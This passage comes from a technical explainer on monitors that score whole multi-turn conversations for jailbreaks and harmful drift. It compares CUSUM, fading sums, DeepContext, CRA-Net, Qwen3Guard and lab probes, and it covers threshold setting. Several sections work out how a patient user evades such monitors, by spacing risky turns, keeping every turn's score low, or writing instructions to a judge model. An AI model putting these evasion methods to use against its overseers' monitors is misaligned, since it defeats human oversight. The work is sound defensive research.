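| With imagined attacks only | 86.2% | 25.6% | 1.01 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that CUSUM is essential for suppressing false alarms. The version without it flagged more harmless conversations, but it also caught more attacks and caught them earlier. With a stricter threshold, that version might have matched the full system's balance between detections and false alarms. To show that accumulation helps, they needed to compare the two versions at the same false positive rate.

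There is stronger evidence for using the imagined continuations, since removing them made all three figures worse. Comparing attack continuations with harmless ones also matters, because when the system generated only attacks, it flagged a quarter of the harmless conversations.

GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations in these tests, one on the same topic as each attack. If any of the three judges flagged a turn, the researchers had GPT-4o write another conversation. This filter excludes the awkward but legitimate sessions that cause false alarms in practice. The harmless conversations may also differ in style from the attacks, which came from other systems. Yan and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5-7B as the assistant. The monitoring system also needs access to the assistant's internal activity, which an operator who uses a model through an API usually doesn't have.

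### How much to forget

Every rule for combining turns also determines how quickly old evidence loses its effect. The table shows this for fading sums that keep different fractions of their previous value. The harmless session scores 0.05 at every turn. The last column extends the seven-turn example by ten turns that each score 0.05.

| Fraction kept | Harmless session at turn 50 | Example at turn 7 | Example after ten harmless turns |
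|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.76 | 1.45 |
| 1 (no fading) | 2.50 | 1.95 | 2.45 |

If earlier turn scores never fade, fifty harmless turns add up to a higher score than the drifting session, so the rule penalises people for talking at length. If they fade quickly, a user who notices that the assistant has become cautious can chat about something else for ten turns, then continue with almost none of the earlier risk left in the session score.

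A patient user can also spread out the risky turns from the beginning. Suppose a running sum keeps 80% of its previous value each turn and triggers an alarm at 1.0. If one turn in three scores 0.45 and the others score 0.05, the sum eventually peaks at 1.07 and triggers the alarm. With one risky turn in four, the sum peaks at only 0.93 and never triggers it. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can evade detection by mixing in harmless turns or staying below the level at which a fading record would react.

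CUSUM lowers the running score differently, by subtracting an amount that depends on how harmless the new turn looks, and the score can fall quickly. With a reference value of −1.5, a turn at 0.05 subtracts 1.44, so three such turns erase the example's score of 4.04. A user who alternates between turns at 0.45 and 0.05 never gets above 1.30, less than half of what the example reaches at turn 6. The fading sum would handle this user better, since it would climb to 1.36.

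An operator can limit the problem by capping how much one turn may subtract. If the cap is 0.3, the three harmless turns lower the example's total only to 3.14, and alternating between the two kinds of turn adds one point every two turns. The cap also raises the average contribution of harmless turns, so the operator must check that this average is still negative. If it isn't, the statistic will climb in long harmless sessions, as it does when the reference value is too low.

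A system could also keep two totals, one that fades within a few turns and one that lasts for the whole session, and set a higher alarm threshold for the session-long total. This would catch some users who spread risky requests over many turns, but it would also cause more false alarms in very long conversations.

How fast evidence fades should also depend on the type of evidence. A strange remark at turn 3 is weak evidence of risk at turn 40, but the user still has whatever the assistant disclosed. For very long sessions, Mishra and colleagues suggest letting old disclosures fade so that the index reflects recent exposure. They also suggest keeping in memory only the people and organisations that are riskiest or were mentioned recently. The memory limit seems safer because it saves storage without treating a disclosure as undone. Signs of distress shouldn't fade within a few turns either,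 because the job applicant who saw no point in applying anywhere may still be distressed after ten turns on the layout of a CV.

### Dependent turns and users who adapt

Yan and colleagues justify their choice of CUSUM by calling it provably optimal, but the optimality theorems apply to a narrower problem. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) summarises them. In 1971, Gary Lorden considered detection rules that average at least $\gamma$ observations before a false alarm. He showed that a CUSUM with an alarm value of $\log \gamma$ meets this condition and has close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when $\gamma$ is very large. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for every $\gamma$ if its alarm value is set so that the average is exactly $\gamma$.

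The delay is approximately $\log \gamma$ divided by the average log-likelihood ratio after the change. If a false alarm every 1,000 turns is acceptable and each drifting turn adds 1.0 to the score on average, the alarm takes about seven turns ($\log 1000 = 6.9$), and many conversations end before that.

These results assume independent observations with known densities, and they apply only to the true log-likelihood ratio. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) notes that they don't cover its own substitute for the ratio and claims no optimality for it. A classifier's log-odds minus a convenient constant is also a substitute, and it equals the true ratio only if the classifier is well calibrated and the constant is correct.

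The independence assumption fails in nearly every conversation. If a novelist works on a crime story for twenty turns and each turn scores 0.30, each score adds 0.65 to the CUSUM. By the fifth turn the total is 3.26, higher than the drifting example's total at turn 6. The rule counts the five scores as separate pieces of evidence, but they all have the same cause. After the first turn or two, another 0.30 provides almost no new information.

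Scores that take the history into account make this worse. SafeDream computes each score from the whole conversation so far, so an alarming message at turn 2 can also raise the scores at turns 3, 4 and 5, and CUSUM may count it four times. A classifier that judges each reply in context has the same problem, though it is otherwise a good choice. An operator who uses one could take its latest score as the session score instead of accumulating scores, or add up only the increases.

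Part of the theory extends to dependent observations. In 1998, Tze Leung Lai replaced $f_0(x_i)$ and $f_1(x_i)$ with the probability of each observation given all the earlier ones, and proved that CUSUM is still optimal in the limit of very rare false alarms, under certain conditions. *Asymptotic Optimality in Bayesian Change-Point Detection Problems* mentions a similar proof for hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state governs what is observed. With Lai's version, the novelist's fifth turn would add very little, because a score of 0.30 is expected after the first four. But the designer would need to know how harmless and harmful conversations typically continue from any history. The guarantee also offers little assurance for a session of seven turns with a realistic false alarm rate.

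Users who adapt to the monitor pose another problem. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) points out that users adjust to earlier answers, and suggests looking for changes in the distribution of scores given the past. Xie mainly wants to detect when a deployed system starts behaving differently, but the description also fits a single session.

*Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) explains that Lorden's criterion takes the worst case over starting times that may depend on everything observed so far. The theorem therefore already accounts for a user who waits to start until the statistic is at zero. It doesn't cover a user who also chooses what the later turns look like, because it assumes that observations after the change follow a fixed distribution $f_1$.

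With a reference value of −1.5, such a user can hold the CUSUM at zero for any length of session by keeping every turn score below 0.18. At 0.15 per turn, the fading sum levels off at 0.75, below an alarm value of 1.0. A sum without fading would eventually reach the alarm value, but it would also flag every long harmless session. To catch this user, the operator needs turn scores that are harder to keep low, such as scores that count what the assistant has disclosed.

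## Using a trained model to judge the whole conversation

With fading sums and CUSUM, the designer decides in advance how long a risky turn should affect the score. A trained model can learn this from labelled conversations instead. One option is a language model that rereads the transcript after every turn. The other is a recurrent neural network, which processes only the newest turn and combines it with a compact memory of the earlier ones.

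| | Language model that rereads the transcript | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Turns processed in a 50-turn session | 1,275 | 50 |
| Delay | Usually grows with the conversation | Depends only on the newest turn |
| Explanation | Can state a reason in words | Gives a score, sometimes with the contribution of each input |
| What it can lose | Turns outside its window, or details buried in a long text | Anything that has dropped out of the memory |

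If a model processes the whole conversation again after every turn, it processes 1,275 turns over a 50-turn conversation, because it processes one turn the first time, two the second time, and so on. Prompt caching avoids much of this repeated work by storing the calculations for text that hasn't changed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* relies on prompt caching to check Claude's replies while Claude is still writing them.

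Mishra and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model, can judge one of their eight-turn sessions for about $0.0003, with a delay of one to three seconds. They consider this impractical even at moderate scale. Judging a session after each of its eight turns would require processing about 4.5 times as much text as judging it once at the end, so a million sessions would cost roughly $1,400. Many operators could afford that. The delay and the need to send private conversations to another company are better objections.

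A language model can also explain its verdict. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), a judge model receives a written definition of one type of harm and the full conversation. It returns a reason of under 200 characters, separate yes-or-no verdicts on intent and content, and a confidence score from 1 to 5. A reviewer can check the reason against the transcript, though the model may have reached its verdict for other reasons.

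The judge's input includes the user's text, so the user can try to write instructions to the judge in it. The prompt therefore puts the conversation between unique markers, with an instruction to treat everything inside them as data. A recurrent network has no instructions to override, but users can still look for wording that lowers the score it gives.

### DeepContext step by step

In February 2026, the guardrail company Highflame published *DeepContext*, which describes a recurrent monitor of the same name. At each turn, a fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model for analysing text, first converts the new message into an embedding $e_t$ of 1,024 numbers. Words that matter for known attacks get more weight. The paper defines this step for the user's messages, but its example transcripts also show scores for the assistant's replies.

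A gated recurrent unit (GRU) then updates the memory $h_t$, a list of 2,048 numbers:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z e_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r e_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$

$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh\big(W e_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b\big)$$

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

Training sets the values of all the $W$, $U$ and $b$ terms. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old memory goes into a proposed new memory, $\tilde{h}_t$. The update gate $z_t$ controls how far the proposal replaces the old memory. Both gates take values between 0 and 1. DeepContext stacks three of these units.

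If the memory is a single number with an old value of 0.2, a proposed value of 0.9 and an update gate of 0.25, the new value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.375. With a constant gate, the memory would be an exponential moving average of the proposals. But the GRU calculates a new gate value at every turn, for every number in the memory. If small talk produces a gate value of 0.02, ten turns of it leave about 82% of the old value, compared with about 6% for a constant gate of 0.25.

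A memory that changes gradually could smooth out a single blatant request. The third step therefore adds a shortcut, which joins an expanded version of the memory, $\phi(h_t)$, to the embedding of the current turn:

$$R_t = [\phi(h_t);\, e_t]$$

Finally, a classifier converts $R_t$ into a probability that the conversation is a jailbreak. Because it receives both parts, it can react to a slow build-up or to one openly harmful message.

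Highflame trained the system on 437,058 conversations, about 20% of them malicious. The training method multiplies the usual penalty for each example by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The factor is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.16 when it is 0.6, so borderline examples have much more influence than easy ones.

The main risk of this design is that the model can't recover information once it has dropped out of the memory, even if a later turn makes it important. The encoder may also lose information before it reaches the memory. In the office assistant example, the questions contain none of the words typical of known attacks, so their embeddings may barely record which employee the user is asking about.

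### How well DeepContext did

The test used 210 multi-turn jailbreaks, with a median of seven turns, and 800 harmless conversations, with a median of four. The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

It is 1 for a perfect detector and close to 0 if either precision or recall is close to 0. The last column below gives approximate false positive rates calculated from the published figures.

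| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 86% | 0.84 | 3.5% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 60% | 76% | 0.67 | 5.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 57% | 83% | 0.67 | 3.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 55% | 81% | 0.65 | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 42% | 65% | 0.51 | 5.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 36% | 84% | 0.51 | 1.8% |

Granite Guardian and GPT-5 nano are the fairest comparisons because their false positive rates are close to DeepContext's. DeepContext caught 83% of the jailbreaks, Granite Guardian caught 57%, and GPT-5 nano caught 55%.

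Like precision, F1 falls when jailbreaks are rare. With one jailbreak for every hundred harmless conversations, DeepContext's precision would be about 19% and its F1 about 0.31.

DeepContext flagged jailbreaks after 4.24 turns on average. That average appears to be measured from the start of the conversation and to exclude missed jailbreaks. Qwen3Guard had the lowest average, 3.12 turns, but it missed almost two thirds of the jailbreaks.

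DeepContext took 19 milliseconds per turn on both a powerful A100 graphics processor and a much smaller T4, and 474 milliseconds without a graphics processor. On the A100, Llama Guard 4 took 43 milliseconds and Qwen3Guard took 64. For Granite Guardian, the paper gives 125 milliseconds in its results and 1,430 in its discussion. Few people would notice a delay of 43 or 64 milliseconds in a chat, so DeepContext's speed is more useful for saving computing costs than for sparing users a wait.

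There is good reason to doubt that the lead over the other guardrails would be as large on other tests. Highflame was testing its own system, and three of the test's sources also supplied training data. Those sources supplied 70 of the 210 jailbreaks and 200 of the 800 harmless conversations in the test. Highflame says it kept the individual test conversations out of training, but a model can still learn the style of a source. The published list of sources covers only about 170,000 of the training conversations, so outsiders can't check the rest for further overlap.

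The test also doesn't show that the memory is responsible for DeepContext's lead. On JailbreakBench, a set of single prompts with no conversation history, DeepContext reached an F1 of 0.98 and the next best model, Qwen3Guard, reached 0.88, so part of DeepContext's advantage must come from the encoder or the training data. To isolate the effect of the memory, Highflame would have to train the same encoder on the same conversations without the GRU.

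### Full history against a recent window

Highflame gave the four language models in the test either the whole conversation or only its last five turns. The F1 scores in the previous table are the better of the two results.

| Model | Full history | Last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 0.42 | 0.51 |

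The difference for Granite Guardian is too small to mean much with 210 jailbreaks, but Llama Guard 4 did clearly worse with the full history. Highflame's explanation is that harmless early turns dilute the signs of an attack. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that recall fell when they placed harmful passages in longer texts.

Old turns may still be useful despite this result. The median jailbreak had seven turns, so a five-turn window covered most of a typical attack. If a user of the office assistant learns a colleague's team, office and working days, talks about a spreadsheet for five turns, and then asks when that colleague leaves, the window contains nothing about the colleague except the last question. *DeepContext* also objects to windows because an attacker can spread the steps over more turns than the window holds.

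An operator could give the guard model the last five turns together with a short record of earlier disclosures, refusals and stated intentions. The input would stay short and still include the most important facts, as long as the record was accurate. Running the guard twice, once on the last five turns and once on the full history, would avoid relying on the record but would take more computing and produce more false alarms.

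### CRA-Net

Mishra and colleagues built a much smaller recurrent monitor, CRA-Net, which receives eight numbers per turn instead of the text itself. Three are their signals for drift, disclosure and refusals. The others are the length of the reply, the position of the turn, the number of newly mentioned names, the probability that the reply is a refusal, and the score from an ordinary turn-level filter. A GRU combines these inputs with a memory of 128 numbers to produce a risk score.

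The paper describes two GRU layers but reports about 52,000 parameters. A two-layer network with the dimensions it gives would have about 150,000, so the reported count fits a single layer. Both counts are far smaller than a language model's.

During training, each turn gets the label of its whole session, and later turns count more because the risk should be easier to see by then. The network could learn shortcuts, such as a pattern that appears only in split-up requests. To discourage this, the "family-adversarial" version adds a helper network trained to identify the type of risk from the memory. Training adjusts the memory to make the helper's task harder while still separating harmful sessions from harmless ones. A similar helper discourages the network from relying on session length.

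The adjustment helped when the researchers reworded their artificial sessions. The ordinary version's AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.829, while the family-adversarial version's stayed at 0.919. The researchers then tested both versions on the 750 reportedly human-written attacks and 222 ordinary chats on which the weighted sum had scored 0.063. Neither version had been trained on these conversations.

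| Detector | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CRA-Net | 0.919 | 0.890–0.943 |
| CRA-Net, family-adversarial | 0.929 | 0.903–0.953 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.695 | 0.643–0.741 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 0.997 | 0.989–1.000 |

This is a good result for such a small network, but the two versions performed too similarly to rank. At 90% recall, the better one still flagged 15% of the ordinary chats. CRA-Net also did badly on some types of risk it had not trained on, and its alarm threshold did not transfer well from the artificial sessions.

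The harmful sessions come from a dataset called CoSafe and the harmless ones from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users chose to share. Any systematic difference between the two collections could affect the scores. For example, reply length is one of CRA-Net's inputs, and the assistants in one collection may have given longer answers. A set of harmful and harmless sessions from the same source would be a stronger test.

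CRA-Net is hardly faster than the guard model Llama Guard 3 unless the operator stores earlier results. Its GRU takes only 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn session, but calculating the three signals takes 73 milliseconds for each turn. In the same timings, Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds for an entire eight-turn transcript.

CRA-Net's decisions are easier to explain than DeepContext's because its inputs have names. Mishra and colleagues propose attaching a "decision certificate" to each alarm, which might record that drift had risen since turn 4 and refusals had declined over the last three replies. The 2,048 numbers in DeepContext don't have named meanings like these. Highflame suggests keeping them as an audit trail, but also proposes adding fixed rules in future to make decisions explainable.

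### Two opposite results for Qwen3Guard

The two studies got very different results for Qwen3Guard. Highflame found a recall of only 36%, while Mishra and colleagues found that it ranked harmful sessions above harmless ones almost perfectly. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because Highflame tested the 8-billion-parameter version, which one would expect to do better than the 0.6-billion-parameter version Mishra and colleagues tested.

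Part of the disagreement may come from comparing recall, which depends on the threshold for calling a conversation unsafe, with AUROC, which doesn't. Qwen3Guard's recall of 36% at a false positive rate of 1.8% could go with an AUROC of up to 0.988 if nearly all the attacks it missed scored above the harmless conversations it didn't flag. Highflame didn't publish the ranking, so the real AUROC could be far lower.

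Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", and its results can depend heavily on how those cases are counted. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives results for a strict mode, which counts them as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. On one test, the 4-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 84.8% in strict mode and 40.5% in loose mode. Highflame doesn't state how it counted controversial cases, and counting them as safe would lower recall.

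The two tests also used different conversations. Highflame drew its jailbreaks, some written by people and some by programs, from six sources, and they ran to as many as 49 turns. Its harmless conversations included technical instructions and requests to call software functions. Mishra and colleagues used short conversations, with one source for attacks and one for ordinary chats. A guard model could do very well on their test if the attacks contained openly harmful subjects and the chats didn't.

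A judge's score also depends on which conversations count as harmless. GPT-4o-mini separated the artificial sessions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. Its AUROC fell to 0.659 when Mishra and colleagues had it separate gradual escalation from a class of mostly single-turn direct attacks. The judge may have been right to call both groups harmful, even though the labels treated the second group as negative.

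The gap may depend on what the model is asked to judge. Input length can't explain it, since Qwen3Guard had the same F1 in Highflame's test with five turns as with the full history. A guard asked to judge only the latest reply will label a refusal safe, even when the user has spent ten turns attempting a jailbreak. *TRACE* also has Llama Guard 3 judge the last message, but instructs it to label a harmless-looking message unsafe if the conversation is heading toward harm.

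Mishra and colleagues' figures for Qwen3Guard also contradict each other. Beside the AUROC of 0.997, they print a false positive rate of 100% at 90% recall. Let $f$ be the false positive rate at which recall first reaches 90%. Recall is at most 0.9 below that point and at most 1 above it, so

$$\text{AUROC} \leq 0.9f + (1 - f) = 1 - 0.1f$$

With $f = 1$, the AUROC could be no higher than 0.90. An AUROC of 0.997 requires an $f$ of 3% or less.

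Tied scores are a likely cause. If the program recorded only "safe" or "unsafe", nearly all the sessions in each class would share one score, and a badly chosen threshold would flag everything. Mishra and colleagues report the same combination for one version of CRA-Net, with an AUROC of 1.000 and a false positive rate of 100%, and attribute it to scores bunched near 1. A bad threshold wouldn't affect the AUROC, but someone should check the 0.997 against the raw scores before relying on it.

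The results probably differ mostly because the tests used different conversations and treated borderline verdicts differently. Running both sizes of Qwen3Guard on both sets of conversations, with the same instructions and published scores, would resolve much of the disagreement. Until then, neither result is a good basis for predicting how Qwen3Guard would perform on another operator's traffic.

### Classifiers at the large laboratories

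Anthropic and Google DeepMind combine a language model with an activation probe, a small classifier that uses the internal activity the assistant's model already produces as it processes text. The probe therefore adds almost no computation but, like SafeDream, requires access to the model's internals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a production system in which a probe checks Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies as the model writes them. When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. The safeguards needed 3.5% as much computing as Anthropic's previous generation of safeguards.

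Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for an earlier two-stage version. This suggests that Anthropic made the system about eight times cheaper without a large loss of protection. The result doesn't show that the new system is harder to break, because the earlier rate would give only 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. The system doesn't keep a running risk score for the session.

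In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes and Gemini models on requests for help with cyberattacks. They checked only the input, not the replies. Their artificial multi-turn attacks began harmlessly and became openly malicious, while the harmless look-alikes discussed security but never became openly malicious.

| Classifier | Missed short attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Flagged harmless look-alikes (multi-turn) |
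|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 26.3% | 11.5% |

All three missed a larger share of the multi-turn attacks, even though those attacks ended with explicit requests. Sessions in which no message reveals the aim would probably be even harder to catch. The percentages for the look-alikes are consistent with a set of only 61 conversations, of which Flash would have flagged 12 and the probe 7. Those counts are too small to rank the two on false alarms. Both Gemini models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

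The probes also missed attacks when long text diluted the evidence. In very long prompts filled with program code, a probe that combined evidence from the whole text missed 88% of attacks. The selected probe averages its evidence over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average, which reduced the misses to 3%. This works well when one passage gives the attack away, but it may help less when the harm comes from combining passages that are innocent separately. Even then, the model's activity at each token can reflect earlier text.

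The probe gave inconclusive results for roughly 8% of prompts. Passing these to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either classifier alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a two-stage system from OpenAI. For biological risks, the first classifier checks only whether the content concerns biology, and a second, which uses more compute, then looks for harm. A topic filter like the first could suit requests split into innocent-looking parts, because each part still belongs to the topic. It would help less with collected personal facts, which can come up in a conversation on any subject.

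In all these systems, the second classifier never examines a conversation that the first one confidently passes. To catch slow drift, an operator could also send the second classifier any session whose running score is rising, even if the latest turn looks harmless. The operator could estimate how much the first classifier misses by sending a small random sample of the other sessions too.

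## Setting the alarm threshold

A lower alarm threshold catches more harmful sessions and catches them earlier, but it also flags more harmless ones. In most applications harmless sessions vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

### How rarity lowers precision

Corll's pattern-matching filter had a recall of 90.8% and a false positive rate of 1.20%. Suppose it checks a million sessions, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. At those rates it flags 908 of the 1,000 harmful sessions and 11,988 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 908 / (908 + 11,988), or about 7%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of sessions that are harmful, $R$ is the recall and $F$ is the false positive rate,

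$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

The table applies this formula to the same filter at different levels of rarity.

| Harmful sessions | Correct flags per million sessions | False flags per million sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 454,000 | 6,000 | 98.7% |
| 5.5% | 49,940 | 11,340 | 81.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,080 | 11,880 | 43.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 908 | 11,988 | 7.0% |
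| 1 in 10,000 | 91 | 11,999 | 0.75% |

The second row matches Corll's test set, in which 588 of 10,654 conversations were attacks. Corll concludes from the 81.5% precision that the patterns are specific enough for production. That would be reasonable for a service where one conversation in 18 is an attack. If only one in 1,000 is an attack, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1.20% to 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct.

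Test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases make precision look even better. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, therefore recalculates precision for traffic that is 1%, 5% or 10% harmful. It uses the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for recall and the upper end for the false positive rate. This precaution is sensible because a small test with no false positives would otherwise imply perfect precision, however rare harm was.

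Published estimates of how often serious problems occur in real use are mostly well under 1%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real use of language models, found signs of severe user vulnerability in about one conversation in 300 and estimates that about one in 1,300 could severely distort the user's view of reality. These figures count different things, and a vulnerable user's session isn't necessarily harmful, so an operator can use them only as a rough guide.

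Harmful sessions can be much more common in a specialised product. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing an automated judge's verdicts, and found a risk of suicide or self-harm in six. The judge had flagged all six and five others, which gives a precision of 55% and a false positive rate of 0.84%. If only one session in 1,000 were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 11%.

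Six cases are too few to measure recall well, and the 95% interval runs from 54% to 100%. The six authors, four of whom work for Ash's maker, chose a setting that favoured recall over precision because clinicians review the judge's flags, so a false flag takes only a few minutes of a clinician's time.

### False alarms over many turns

A session monitor checks for risk after every turn, so a long session gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check of a harmless session has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 turns is

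$$1 - 0.99^{30} = 26\%$$

If the monitor checks every turn with a 1% false alarm rate, and the errors are independent, it will flag about 10% of harmless ten-turn sessions and 63% of harmless 100-turn sessions. To flag only 1% of harmless 30-turn sessions, the operator would need a false alarm rate of about 0.03% per check.

If false alarms were independent across turns, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate at each turn would flag 26% of harmless 30-turn sessions. False alarms tend to cluster in the same sessions, so the actual share is probably lower. It can be anywhere from 1% to 30%, depending on how false alarms are correlated across turns, and the operator can measure it only by running the monitor on real sessions. Longer sessions have more turns that can trigger a false alarm, so a threshold set on eight-turn sessions will usually flag a larger share of 50-turn sessions.

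Statisticians often describe the false alarm rate by the average time to a false alarm, which is the average number of harmless turns the monitor would process before its first alarm. If each harmless turn has an independent 1% chance of triggering an alarm, that average is 100 turns. This makes false alarms seem rarer than they are, because the monitor would flag half of all harmless sessions by turn 69.

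A higher threshold lengthens this average, but it also delays the alarm in harmful sessions. The table shows this trade-off for CUSUM, with delays estimated using the earlier approximation.

| Average turns to a false alarm | Harmless 30-turn sessions flagged | Delay if each drifting turn adds 1.0 | Delay if each drifting turn adds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 4.6 turns | 9.2 turns |
| 1,000 | 3% | 6.9 turns | 13.8 turns |
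| 10,000 | 0.3% | 9.2 turns | 18.4 turns |
| 100,000 | 0.03% | 11.5 turns | 23.0 turns |

The second column assumes that a false alarm is equally likely at every turn. CUSUM starts each session at zero, so it would flag somewhat fewer short sessions than the table shows.

Reducing false alarms tenfold delays the alarm by 2.3 turns in the third column and 4.6 in the fourth. If one session in 1,000 is harmful and sessions last 30 turns, a monitor would need to average roughly 33,000 turns between false alarms for half of its flags to be correct. At that threshold, the alarm would come after about ten drifting turns. More informative turn scores would shorten this delay without causing more false alarms, which changing the threshold cannot do.

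### Deriving a threshold from costs

The right balance depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let $p$ be the probability that the session is harmful, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of acting on a harmless session, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of failing to act on a harmful one. The expected cost of acting is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ and the expected cost of not acting is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Acting is cheaper when

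$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is 50 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The ratio of 50 is a judgement, so an operator should also try other values. A ratio of 20 gives a threshold of 4.8%, and a ratio of 200 gives 0.5%.

With a ratio of 50, catching one harmful session justifies up to 50 false alarms, so low precision can be acceptable. When one session in 1,000 is harmful, Corll's filter raises about 13 false alarms for each correct one, which is well within that limit. When one in 10,000 is harmful, it raises about 132 and does more harm than good. Even in the first case, some flags may not be worth acting on, because sessions just over the threshold are usually less likely to be harmful than the average flagged session.

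The loss from a miss should include only the harm that the action would have prevented. Suppose a more cautious reply does 1 unit of harm in a harmless session and prevents 100 units in a harmful one. Its threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. Ending the session does 50 units of harm if the session is harmless and prevents 150 units if it is harmful, so its threshold appears to be 50/200, or 25%.

But the monitor could send the cautious reply instead. Compared with that, ending the session hurts a harmless user by 49 more units and prevents 50 more units of harm in a harmful session, so the threshold for ending it is 49/99, or about 49%. Severe actions therefore need much stronger evidence than mild ones, especially if a mild action already prevents most of the harm. Even a mild action, such as a warning, isn't worth taking at any threshold if it changes nothing in harmful sessions.

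### Turning scores into probabilities

A cost-based threshold works only if the session score is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 2% of sessions scoring 0.02 are harmful. Most monitors don't produce such scores. Mishra and colleagues warn that their reference signals produce relative indicators, not calibrated probabilities of harm.

An operator can use labelled sessions to convert scores to probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, with one number for its steepness and another for its position. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down, so it can follow other shapes but needs more data. Mishra and colleagues suggest either method for setting the threshold.

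If half of the labelled sessions are harmful, the converted scores will be far too high for real traffic. Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let $s$ be a calibrated score from such a balanced set, and let $\pi$ again be the share of real sessions that are harmful. Then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{s}{1-s}$$

When one session in 1,000 is harmful, a session that scores 0.90 has only a 0.9% probability of being harmful. It would have to score 0.952 to reach the 2% threshold, or 0.995 if only one session in 10,000 were harmful. The correction assumes that real harmful and harmless sessions resemble the labelled ones, which is doubtful if a program wrote the labelled ones.

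Mishra and colleagues apply temperature scaling to CRA-Net, their small recurrent network, which means dividing the log-odds of every score by the same number. This can make an overconfident model's scores less extreme, but a score of 0.5 always stays at 0.5. Temperature scaling alone therefore can't correct for harmful sessions being rarer in real use than in the artificial data, where half the sessions were harmful.

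### Thresholds that flag every chat or none

Mishra and colleagues found that a threshold set on artificial sessions can fail badly on real ones. They set CRA-Net's thresholds to reach 90% recall on artificial validation sessions, then applied them to about 1,000 ordinary ShareGPT chats. The table shows the results for the family-adversarial version of the network, trained on three sets of artificial sessions.

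| Artificial sessions | Threshold | Ordinary chats flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three types of risk, original wording | 0.667 | 60% |
| Three types of risk, reworded | 0.697 | 0% |
| Five types of risk, reworded | 0.476 | 100% |

(The paper's text gives 0% for the first row, which contradicts its table.) The same procedure gave false positive rates from 0% to 100%, and the operator could not have predicted the rate from the artificial results. The simple weighted sum failed in the same way. In an early test, with a threshold of 0.018 taken from another dataset, it flagged all 120 ordinary chats.

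Mishra and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on ordinary chats instead, and then measuring recall. For the network trained on five types of risk, this gave a threshold of 0.492, at which none of the 1,000 chats triggered an alarm. Since all of them had exceeded 0.476, every chat's highest score must lie between 0.476 and 0.492. An update that raised all the scores by 0.016 could therefore make the monitor flag nearly all of these chats.

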